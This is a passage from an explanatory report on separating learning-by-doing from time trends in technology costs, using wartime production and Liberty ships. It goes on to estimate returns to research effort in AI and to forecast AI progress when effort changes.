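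More frequent observations can help separate the two effects when no large shock is available. Levitt and colleagues studied defects in a car factory. In their weekly data, the estimated effects of experience and time had opposite signs, a typical symptom of two variables that move together. The problem disappeared when they used daily data.

For individual tasks, such as rolling cigars or reading upside-down text, psychologists can settle the question by experiment. The experimenter decides how much each person practises, so improvement can't have caused the practice. Nobody can run such an experiment on whole industries, but a war can have nearly the same effect on how much they produce.

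### American production in the Second World War

American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. Production then levelled off and fell as the war ended. This period is close to ideal for separating the effect of effort from the effect of time, because the war, rather than the price of tanks, caused enormous changes in effort.

Lafond and colleagues support that second point with procurement records. In 1940 officials had twelve criteria for placing contracts, including price. In March 1942 the new War Production Board set three: speed of delivery, saving the best facilities for the hardest items, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. An official review in 1943 included the remark that "a war cannot be run like an industry". Cost still had some influence, since the government may have favoured the cheaper of two similar planes, and an efficient supplier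 could hope for more orders.

They assembled three sets of data. The first has monthly figures for labour per unit at factories making 152 kinds of aircraft, ships and vehicles. The second has unit costs for 523 military products of every kind, but only at two dates, one early in the war and one late. The third has monthly indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department. For each set they related changes in cost to time, cumulative production and current production:

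change in log C = −h + ω × (change in log Q) + s × (change in log q) + noise

The main estimates exclude current production (q) because its effect was negligible after controlling for time and experience, measured by cumulative production (Q). This is evidence against economies of scale as the main explanation, at least in wartime.

| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall in cost due to time |
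|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

In the published version (2022), Lafond and colleagues call the contributions of production and time "roughly similar". Production did speed up the fall in cost, but by less than a plain experience curve implies. With the contract prices, the plain curve predicts that doubling cumulative production cuts costs by 12%, whereas the estimate that allows for time gives 7%.

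The labour figures are the most convincing of the three. When the researchers fitted 118 of the series separately, most of the exponents hardly changed after they added a time trend, whereas Nordhaus's had changed drastically. The contract prices, which come from only seven series, are the weakest. When each series has its own time trend, the effect of experience disappears, although the error is too large to rule out the original estimate. The researchers also left out the Quartermaster branch, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing, because its prices had risen. That is defensible, since American firms had been making clothes for a long time, but it removes the branch that fits the theory worst.

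The results also depend on how much experience firms had before the war. The American aircraft industry built about a fifth as many planes before the war as during it. Factories made 680 P-61 Black Widow fighters, so the researchers assumed that 136 had already existed. They made no such correction to the labour data. Other assumptions about earlier experience often increased the share due to time, so the 33% in the table may be too low. However, the share never went above about 70% under plausible assumptions.

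Two more features of the war affect how far the results apply elsewhere. Firms could renegotiate their contracts to match their actual costs, usually keeping a profit of 5% to 13%, so they had little direct incentive to economise. Experience may lower costs more when the producer keeps the savings. Factories also mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, and sent aircraft elsewhere to be fitted with the weapons that changed most often. A modern industry that replaces its product every two years may retain less of its experience, or improve in ways that a count of units does not measure.

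Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures on research, which grew quickly during the war. Research could therefore account for some of the effect they attribute to experience and some of the effect they attribute to time. They conclude only that a product's cost falls because of something that grows with its own production.

### Liberty ships

Even when a war causes the change in production, other things can change at the same time. Liberty ships were standard cargo vessels that American yards built during the war, and economists have long used them to study learning by doing. In 1965 Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in labour per ship to learning by workers and organisations. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records of investment in the yards and of the quality of the ships, which earlier studies lacked.

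According to Thompson's 1999 draft history of the programme, 16 yards delivered 2,699 ships over four years. They were this fast partly because they built large sections of each ship away from the berth where they assembled the hull. That method needs space, cranes and other equipment, which the yards kept adding.

If each worker has more equipment, labour per ship falls even when nobody learns anything. Suppose labour per ship halves over three doublings of cumulative production, a learning rate of 21%, while equipment per worker doubles. A typical estimate is that the extra equipment alone raises output per worker by 23%, which would reduce labour per ship to 81% of its starting level. Learning then accounts only for the rest of the fall, from 81% to 50%, and the learning rate drops to 15%.

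These numbers are invented, but Thompson found that estimates of learning from real data were similarly sensitive to the new data on capital. Lafond and colleagues read the study as showing that earlier work had largely overestimated learning by doing, and that extra capital explained most of the improvement.

Quality was the other problem, because some Liberty ships developed fractures serious enough to threaten their crews' lives. In the first version of the study, from 1997, Thompson measured quality at Calship, one of the largest yards, by the risk of such fractures, and found that output per worker had risen as quality fell. The yards saved some of the labour by building worse ships, and this saving appears as progress on a curve of labour per ship.

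Whether this counts against effort-based models depends on what a modeller means by effort. Demand for ships also leads yards to invest in cranes, so a government that ordered more ships would get each one for less labour. But the saving in total cost is smaller than the saving in labour, because the cranes cost money. The savings also won't carry over to a yard that has the experience but not the equipment.

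The ships also provide some evidence on forgetting. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used similarly detailed records and found that the yards lost experience much more slowly than earlier researchers had reported, and perhaps not at all. These records let Thompson account for changes in the types of ship each yard built. When a yard switches to an unfamiliar type, labour per ship rises, and a simpler analysis can mistake this for forgetting.

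### Progress without growing experience

Another way to test the role of effort is to look for technologies that improved when effort wasn't growing. Funk and Magee (2015), whom Lafond and colleagues cite, noted that technologies can improve significantly while little production experience accumulates. Some of this improvement happens before a product goes on sale, when there is almost no production, so learning by doing can't explain it.

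This is strong evidence that production is not the only cause of progress, but we can infer little from it about effort in general, because people may still be researching a product that nobody is selling. The effort behind such a product is close to zero if a modeller counts production, but may be large and growing if the modeller counts research.

Magee and colleagues (2016) found exponential improvement in some fields without exponential growth in patents. These fields are a harder case for effort-based models because patents are closer to research. An experience curve based on patents fails there, since Wright's law predicts that progress will slow down noticeably as each doubling of total patents takes longer. At 100 patents a year, for example, the first 1,000 take ten years, doubling to 2,000 takes another ten, and doubling again to 4,000 takes twenty.

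Two explanations are possible. Progress in these fields may have come from elsewhere, for example from better materials or cheaper computers, in which case cutting research in the field would do little harm. Or a steady amount of research may bring a steady percentage improvement, as Jones's idea production function predicts when β is 0, and cutting research would then slow progress at once. Patent counts that merely fail to grow can't distinguish these explanations. A field in which research rose or fell sharply would be a better test. Patents may also be a bad measure of effort, since inventors can work harder without filing more of them.

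Data on solar power don't settle the question either. Papineau (2006) studied renewable energy in several countries and found that adding a time trend greatly reduced the estimated effect of experience. The solar estimate in the earlier table has a standard error of about 0.17, so the data are compatible with either a strong effect of production or hardly any.

Engineers can learn more about why a cost fell by splitting it into parts. Suppose a $200 panel produces 100 watts, and some years later a $100 panel produces 200 watts. The cost per watt has fallen from $2 to 50 cents. On a logarithmic scale, half of that fall comes from cheaper panels and half from more power per panel. An analyst can then ask what caused each half. Records might show that the extra power came from university laboratories and the cheaper panels from larger factories, in which case buying more panels would mainly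 affect the price per panel. The split doesn't prove any of this, but it gives the analyst two specific questions that company records and engineers can help to answer.

### How to judge a causal claim

Someone who claims that more effort will speed up progress in a technology should be able to point to a time when effort changed and the rate of progress changed as a result. An analyst can check such a claim in four steps.

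1. **Find a shock to effort.** Wars, embargoes, new subsidies and sudden budget cuts are candidates. The shock has to be large enough to show up in the cumulative total, so a brief dip in annual production is rarely enough. A record without any shock can support a forecast along the old path, but not a claim about cause.

2. **Check that the technology's own progress didn't cause the shock.** Investors often put money into a field because it has just had a breakthrough, and the analyst would then credit the money with the effects of the breakthrough. Documents from the time can help, as the wartime procurement rules did. So can the order of events, although firms may expand before an improvement that they expect. If the shock hit several products for the same outside reason, a breakthrough in one of them is a less likely explanation.

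3. **Compare progress before and after.** The analyst should include a time trend and see how far the exponent moves. The speed of the response also matters. If cost falls at once and rises again when production drops, economies of scale are the likely reason. If the fall in cost begins years later, the extra money may have paid for research. A slump is as useful as a boom, because cumulative production keeps growing slowly when annual production collapses.

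4. **Look for simultaneous changes in quality and capital.** The Liberty ships needed less labour partly because the yards had more equipment and partly because the ships were worse. The opposite error is possible too, if firms use what they have learned to make a better product at the same price. The analyst should therefore compare total cost with labour, and check failure rates or performance alongside both.

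Few technologies pass all four steps. Even in American war production, which comes closest, between a third and 70% of the fall in cost came from causes other than a product's own experience. A forecaster with no shock to study can use that range as a rough guide and run the forecast twice, once with the exponent at its full measured value and once at about half that. If both forecasts lead to the same decision, the forecaster can make it without first settling how much of the fall in cost was due to experience.

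## Measuring research effort and its returns in AI

Fitting Jones's idea production function to AI requires one data series for progress and another for research effort. Both are harder to find than for aircraft or chips, because AI has no unit of output like a plane or a transistor, and the leading laboratories publish little about their staff, their experiments or the computing behind each new model. In a September 2026 review by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Using the highest figure instead of the lowest makes the estimated return to research effort more than five times as large.

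### What counts as progress

Algorithmic efficiency, the A in Jones's equation, triples if a new method reaches an older model's performance with a third of the training computation. Erdil and colleagues describe two ways to measure it, though neither fully satisfies them. One is to choose a benchmark and a score, and track how much computation it takes to reach that score each year. The other is to fit an equation that predicts performance from computation and other resources, and attribute any gains those resources don't explain to better algorithms.

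The rate of progress measured with a fixed benchmark depends heavily on the task. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects several results from OpenAI. The computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a set level fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Efficiency doubled every four months for the board game Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota, although those two analyses were rougher and covered shorter periods.

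Algorithmic efficiency leaves out new abilities, because there is no earlier model to compare with. Eth and Davidson give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by modifying GPT-3.5 to hold informative conversations and adding an easy-to-use interface. It is unclear how to express these changes as a saving in computing. Training efficiency also leaves out the cost of running a model after training, which can fall at a different rate.

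The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, covers new capabilities. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more on this index than Opus 4.7, and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. But a laboratory can raise its score with more computing or better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling the training computation adds about 7 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computing, a 16-point gain corresponds to about 12 times as much "effective computing" (computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), but the index doesn't separate the two contributions. A single score also hides uneven progress, such as a large gain in coding with none elsewhere.

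METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a time horizon instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Hours are easier to interpret than index points, but a horizon also combines the effects of computing and algorithms. It applies only to tasks like those METR tests, and a model that succeeds half the time may be of no use to someone who needs the task done every time. METR can also run out of suitable tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set.

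The choice of measure also changes the return to research effort, because the return is a ratio of growth rates. The ECI has no natural zero, so percentage changes in it are meaningless, and Cunningham and colleagues use its exponential instead. On that scale, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%. For the same research, the return is therefore about 6.5 times as large when measured in capability as when measured in efficiency.

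### Why the estimates of efficiency differ

Three of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues report are for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate a threefold gain a year, while Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. The other two cover the whole development process, including the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate 3.5-fold a year, and Ho (2026) estimates 10-fold.

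Estimates for the whole process should be higher, because they include more kinds of improvement. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single techniques applied after pretraining often improved performance in particular domains as much as using five times more computation for training would have. But including more kinds of improvement can't explain the difference between the 3.5-fold and 10-fold estimates, since both cover the whole process.

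Poor data on computing could explain part of it. Laboratories have released little about the training computation of their models since 2024, so outsiders have to estimate it. When efficiency is measured as the progress that computing doesn't explain, an error in the computing estimate produces the opposite error in efficiency. Suppose researchers calculate that efficiency rose 27-fold in three years, or threefold a year. If the newest model used three times as much computing as they thought, efficiency rose only 9-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. If it used a third as much, efficiency rose 4.3-fold a year.

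Even the individual estimates are imprecise. The threefold figure comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023, whose training efficiency doubled about every eight months. Eth and Davidson give a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for that doubling time, or a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. That range easily includes the estimates of 2.5-fold and 3.5-fold and excludes only the 1.5-fold estimate for small models and the 10-fold estimate.

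Some of what researchers count as better algorithms may be better data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Data progress includes filtering pretraining text, which probably gives a one-time boost, and buying or making material for later training. If he is right, spending on data is part of the research effort, but there are hardly any estimates of how much laboratories spend on it.

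### Gains that depend on scale

The gap between Gundlach and colleagues' two figures grows quickly with compounding. Over five years, a gain of 1.5-fold a year multiplies efficiency by 7.6, while a gain of 2.5-fold a year multiplies it by 98, so a single number for algorithmic efficiency can't describe both small and large models.

The usual calculation assumes that capability depends on efficiency multiplied by training computation:

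C = A × T

In this equation C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computation, so A is C divided by T. Cunningham and colleagues regard Gundlach's results as conclusive evidence that this equation is wrong. They give an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of the two, so better algorithms help only a laboratory with enough computing to use them. Suppose A stays at 100. With 10 units of computing, C is 10 × 10, or 100, and dividing by T gives an apparent efficiency of 10. With 100 units, C is 10,000 and the apparent efficiency is 100. An analyst using the first equation would report a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the laboratory had only bought more computers.

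Under the second equation, a laboratory that stopped adding computing would soon get nothing from further discoveries. But this dependence on scale may itself be a result of the growth in computing, because researchers who expected larger computers every year had reason to look for methods that suited large computers. If computing stopped growing, they could look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Eth and Davidson describe a less hopeful possibility, that each increase in scale gave researchers easy improvements nobody had looked for before, and that there would be no more of these if computing stayed fixed.

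Gundlach and colleagues' results fit both accounts. Training computation for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so there is no long period on record in which researchers worked with a fixed amount.

### Staff, experiments and AI labour

The three main inputs to AI research effort are people, computing for experiments, and computing to run AI systems that do research.

The available figures on research staff are headcounts. Epoch AI estimates that total staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found similar growth at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024. Their headcounts don't separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff, so they overstate the growth in research effort if a laboratory hires other staff faster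 than researchers and engineers.

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. There is no good data on how fast experimental computing has grown, so Cunningham and colleagues use the growth rate of the world's total stock of AI computing, about 3.3-fold a year. This rate is right for a laboratory only if its total computing grows as fast as the world's and experiments take a constant share of it.

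Whitfill and Wu started from a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research computing in 2024 for every three dollars on training. By You's figure, research computing was instead nine times as large as the final training runs. The two sources must define research and training differently. This wouldn't affect growth rates if the ratio of research to training computing were constant, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it is.

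Almost no data exist on how much computing laboratories use to run AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That could have been a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

Even a full record of this computing would not be enough, because a better model does more research with the same computing. Cunningham and colleagues represent AI labour as

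K × C^γ

where K is the computing used to run the AI researchers and C is capability, measured by the exponential of the ECI. They put γ (gamma) at 0.15 to 0.3, so one extra ECI point adds as much AI labour as 16% to 35% more computing. That range combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models, so it is rough. Better AI can also take over tasks that previously only people could do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this separately from the gain in research per unit of computing.

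More spending on AI labour may not buy proportionately more progress either. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues report, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model on which human programmers also compete. Each 1% speedup by human programmers cost about $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. This result comes from a single run on one task, so it may not hold elsewhere. If it did, spending ten times as much on AI agents would produce much less than ten times as much research.

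### Combining the inputs

With growth rates for each input, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of total research effort as an average weighted by spending:

g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

Each S is an input's share of R&D spending, and each g is that input's growth rate in natural logarithms. L is human labour, E is computing used for experiments, and K is again the computing that runs AI researchers.

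Spending shares are the right weights if laboratories divide their budgets to get the most research. A laboratory that could get more research from an extra dollar of computing than from an extra dollar of salaries would move money into computing until the returns were equal. If computing then takes two-thirds of the budget, 1% more computing raises research effort by two-thirds of 1%. If the laboratory has misjudged the returns, the shares reflect only what its managers believe about the value of each input.

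Suppose staff grow 2.5-fold a year and take one-third of spending, while experimental computing grows 3.3-fold and takes two-thirds. (The one-third comes from an estimate of the share of researchers' salaries in the cost of training models.) The natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92 and that of 3.3 is 1.19, so

g_R = 1/3 × 0.92 + 2/3 × 1.19 = 1.10

Research effort therefore grows by a factor of e^1.10, or about threefold a year.

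This leaves out AI labour, which was probably reasonable until recently. If AI labour averages 5% of spending over a year in which it grows 100-fold, and the other two inputs share the remaining 95% in the same proportions as before, then g_R is 0.95 × 1.10 + 0.05 × 4.61, or 1.28, and research effort grows 3.6-fold. An input that grows this fast makes a noticeable difference even with a small share of spending, so estimates from before 2025 may be a poor guide to effort today.

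A laboratory's total R&D spending can also be used to estimate growth in effort, which equals growth in spending minus growth in input prices. Suppose spending doubles in a year in which salaries rise 10% and the price of computing falls 30%, with the same split of one-third salaries and two-thirds computing. The weighted price of research has then fallen by about 19%, and effort has grown 2.5-fold. Ordinary inflation figures don't suit this calculation because computing gets cheaper while salaries don't, and no standard price index fits AI research. Cunningham and colleagues also found no published series of laboratories' total R&D spending over time.

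### The return to research effort in AI

Each return in the table is a simple ratio of growth rates, the logarithm of the published efficiency gain divided by the logarithm of the example's threefold growth in effort.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | Source of the gain | Return to research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | Gundlach and colleagues | 0.4 |
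| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | Gundlach and colleagues | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | Ho and colleagues | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | Whole development process | Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | Whole development process | Ho | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use a return of 1 in their calculations, based on threefold growth in both efficiency and effort. Forecasts in which AI does the research depend heavily on whether the return is above or below 1, and published estimates fall on both sides.

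Most of the range of estimated returns comes from the measure of progress. If efficiency grows threefold a year, assuming that staff grows twofold or threefold a year gives a return between 0.9 and 1.1. Counting only staff gives 1.2, and counting only computing gives 0.9. The weights on staff and computing hardly matter because the two have grown at similar rates.

Ho and colleagues' efficiency estimate also covers a different period (2012 to 2023) from the staff figures used to measure effort (2022 to 2025). If effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, the return for that period was higher than 1.

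The simple ratio overstated the return for the chess program Stockfish, where effort grew only 23% a year. It may be more accurate in AI if effort grows faster there. If effort triples every year, two-thirds of all the research ever done dates from the past year, so older research hardly distorts the ratio.

### Returns in other software fields

The chess program Stockfish is the best-documented case in software. Erdil and colleagues measured effort in experiments instead of people, by counting the tests run each day on the platform where developers try out changes to the program. They converted Stockfish's playing strength into efficiency using the known benefit of giving it more time per move. A gain of about 100 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players, counts as a doubling of efficiency.

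They had 255 observations of efficiency, and their best estimates were 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. They estimated the return at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. With a λ of 0.39, doubling the number of tests makes progress only 31% faster, which suggests a lot of duplicated work. Unlike the US productivity data, the chess data provide statistical evidence that effort matters. If effort had no effect, including it in the model would improve the fit this much only about 0.4% of the time. But developers may have run more tests when the program was improving quickly, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for that.

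For each of four other fields, they had one figure for efficiency growth and measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Return to research effort | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months (2012–2022) | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months (2015–2019) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
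| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold) | 2 years (1997–2018) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 6.3 years (1998–2018) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Some of these figures rest on very little evidence. Erdil and colleagues derived the doubling time for SAT solvers by combining the usual two-year doubling for hardware with a statement in a paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The reinforcement learning figure measures how little practice a program needs, not how little computing.

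Counting authors also leaves out computing, as Erdil and colleagues acknowledge. Their figures for computer vision imply that the number of authors grew about 90% a year. If computing for vision experiments grew fourfold a year and made up two-thirds of spending, effort grew about threefold a year, and the return falls from 1.4 to about 0.8. The fourfold growth is an assumption, but computing surely did grow, so returns based on authors alone are probably too high.

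*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, by Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson, included both inputs. It used published results from 96 computer vision models for classifying images and 40 for finding objects in them. It measured progress by how far each model improved on the existing models that researchers were using for comparison. The scale uses odds, so raising accuracy from 80% to 90% raises the odds from 4 to 9, a 2.25-fold improvement.

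One study measured the skill of each research team by training a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and the quality of the journal or conference from the authors' records. On papers the network had not seen, its score explained more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations. A score that predicts citations may still miss some of what makes a researcher good at improving a model.

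Across the two tasks combined, 1% more computing was associated with progress about 0.15% to 0.18% faster, and 1% more human skill with progress about 0.28% to 0.30% faster. Doubling both would speed up progress by 34% to 39%, close to the 31% for chess tests. The estimates imply that a laboratory spending its money well would put 29% to 44% of its budget into computing, while most fields of American science and engineering spend less than 20% on equipment.

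However, this study measures only the computing each team used for the model it reported, and a larger model usually scores better even if nobody has improved the algorithm. Part of the apparent effect of computing on research is therefore the benefit of a larger model. The study also compares models from the same period with each other, so it gives an estimate of λ but not of β, and the return to research effort cannot be calculated without β.

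Eth and Davidson give the highest range of returns for AI software, with a best guess of 1 to 4. They start from the same five results for chess, vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming, so theirs is not independent evidence. They add a rough figure for algorithms in general, whose median efficiency grew 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7%, which implies a return of 4. They then raise the estimate by up to a factor of two because improvements in training combine with improvements in how models run, and by perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities. If hardware stopped growing, they would lower the range to 0.5 to 2. These adjustments are judgements, and they affect the result as much as the data do.

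### Does research need more computing?

Lowering the range for fixed hardware, as Eth and Davidson do, depends on how far extra research labour can make up for a lack of experiments. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a firm raises its computing per worker when workers become 1% more expensive relative to computing. An elasticity above 1 means that the two replace each other easily. Near 0, each is almost useless without more of the other. A standard equation for research effort with equal weights is

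R = (½ × E^p + ½ × L^p)^(1/p)

where p is 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity. Suppose a laboratory suddenly has 100 times as much research labour, perhaps because AI provides it, and no more computing for experiments.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and computing per worker rose even faster than its relative price fell. The first version of their model therefore gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that elasticity, a laboratory should use about 380 times as much computing per worker if computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries, compared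 with ten times as much if the elasticity is 1.

In their second version, researchers need experiments nearly as large as the newest models. Because those models kept growing, each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, so they read this as close to 0. Depending on the version, the same data therefore suggest that labour can largely replace computing or that it can't replace computing at all.

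The second estimate is also weak because Whitfill and Wu had no record of research computing, so they assumed it was one-third of training computing for every laboratory and year. The number of large experiments a laboratory can run is research computing divided by training computing, so this assumption makes it constant. The estimate therefore depends entirely on changes in staff numbers, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but it changed when training computing was added to the equation, which should not have happened if its model were right.

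In their computer vision study, Besiroglu and his co-authors estimated an elasticity close to 1, between these two results. But they used an approximation that is most accurate near 1, and their models date from 2021 or earlier.

Eth and Davidson think researchers could find ways around a shortage of computing power. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Plentiful AI labour could also design experiments better, catch errors before an experiment is run, and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

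Whitfill and Wu's second version allows for extrapolating from small experiments, but this doesn't change the result if the experiments must stay a fixed fraction of the largest model's size. If a useful experiment always takes a thousandth of the largest model's computing, a laboratory can run more experiments than if each were full-sized, but adding labour won't increase that number. Labour removes the limit only if researchers keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Efficient algorithms don't help if researchers use them to make the largest models more capable, because the experiments then have to grow too. The dispute is mainly about whether important discoveries can come from experiments that stay small while the best models improve.

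### What laboratories would have to publish

Outsiders can't settle most of these questions, but the laboratories already have much of the necessary information. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that companies could release without giving away their methods:

- **Training computation for each model since 2024**, including the stages after pretraining. This would reduce the largest source of error in the return.
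- **Efficiency gains at several model sizes**, to show how far progress depends on scale.
- **Research staff by seniority**, with researchers and engineers counted separately.
- **Spending on experiments and on running AI researchers**, by year and by area of research. Without spending shares, nobody can weight the inputs correctly.
- **Total R&D spending**, with a price index that the laboratory calculates from its own costs.

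Even complete accounts would leave the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing uncertain, because laboratories choose the two together. A laboratory could test it directly by giving research teams random amounts of each and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, although varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people could make it cheaper.

The easiest method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with twice of both. Suppose they answer 5%, 10% and 40%. Staff and computing are then strong complements, since doubling both helps far more than the two separate gains added together. The last answer also gives an estimate of λ, since 2^λ = 1.4 implies that λ is about 0.49. These answers would be opinions about a hypothetical change, but from people who decide every week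 whether a project needs another researcher or more computing.

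## Forecasting AI progress when effort changes

The best-known forecast of AI progress extrapolates a trend over time. In March 2025, METR compared the time horizons of 13 models built since 2019. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months and calculated that, if the trend continued, it would reach one month (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), a news report on the study, put the doubling time in 2024 at about three months.

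The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025. Reaching 167 hours would take 7.4 doublings. A model would reach that horizon in the middle of 2029 if each doubling took seven months, or around the end of 2026 if each took three. METR's tests can't show which date is more accurate, because its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours.

Both dates depend on how effort grows, which the trend leaves out. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that the computing OpenAI used for training and experiments grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, at nearly the same rate as the time horizon of the company's models. Extending the time horizon trend therefore assumes that computing will keep growing at that rate.

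For a while in 2026, OpenAI's training effort did not keep pace with calendar time. OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, according to the Associated Press, it paused training of its latest models again until it had more safeguards. A forecast based only on elapsed time counts those weeks the same as any others.

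### Three paths over five years

Jones's idea production function can show how much a change in effort matters. Take λ = β = 1, so that the return to research effort is 1, and let algorithmic efficiency and research effort both start out tripling every year. Cunningham and colleagues use the same return and growth rates. The equation then becomes

dA/dt = R

so each unit of effort adds the same amount to efficiency. If A is 1 today, R has to start at 1.10 units a year (the natural logarithm of 3) for A to triple in the first year. After t years, A is 1 plus all the effort since the start:

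- If effort keeps tripling, A = 3^t.
- If the logarithmic growth rate of effort halves, effort grows 1.73-fold a year and A = 1 + 2 × (3^(t/2) − 1).
- If effort stays flat, A = 1 + 1.10 × t.

The table gives the results, which are arithmetic and not anyone's published forecast.

| Growth of effort | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | Growth in the fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
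| Threefold a year | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 | 243 | 3.0-fold |
| 1.73-fold a year | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 30 | 1.8-fold |
| None | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.2-fold |

Extending the old trend would overstate efficiency after five years by a factor of 8 if the growth of effort halved, and by a factor of 37 if effort stopped growing. After one year the three paths are still close together, and estimates of efficiency are so imprecise that outsiders could easily miss the change until well into the second year.

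The return to research effort alone doesn't determine these numbers. With λ = β = 0.5, the return is still 1 and the first path still gives 243, but the second gives 48 instead of 30, and flat effort gives 14 instead of 6.5. These values of λ and β are not far from the estimates for the chess program Stockfish.

The paths differ less on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. They add 36, 22 and 12 points in five years. A laboratory that slows its research would probably also slow the growth of its training runs. If training computation follows the same three paths as effort, the total gains are 71, 40 and 12 points.

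The same equation gives a rough upper limit for the effect of a pause. Suppose a whole field stops research for two weeks, then resumes at the level of effort it would have reached without the pause. The field is two weeks behind when the pause ends, but only about five days behind a year later, because most of the research ever done by then has taken place since the pause. The 2026 pauses covered training runs at one company, so a two-week pause of that kind should have caused a smaller delay. A long pause, or one that also stops a company from adding computers and staff, is much more serious because it lowers the growth rate of effort.

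### A slowdown in computing

Whitfill and colleagues used a similar model to forecast time horizons. A horizon depends on effective computing, which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency follows Jones's equation with computing for experiments as the only research input. Once growth settles down,

growth of horizon = k × (g_T + λ/β × g_E)

where g_T and g_E are the growth rates of training computation and experimental computing, and k is the percentage rise in the horizon for a 1% rise in effective computing. They estimate k at about 0.45 and cite a return of about 0.95. If both kinds of computing grow fourfold a year, the formula gives a doubling time of 6.8 months, very close to METR's seven. If both growth rates halve, the doubling time becomes 14 months.

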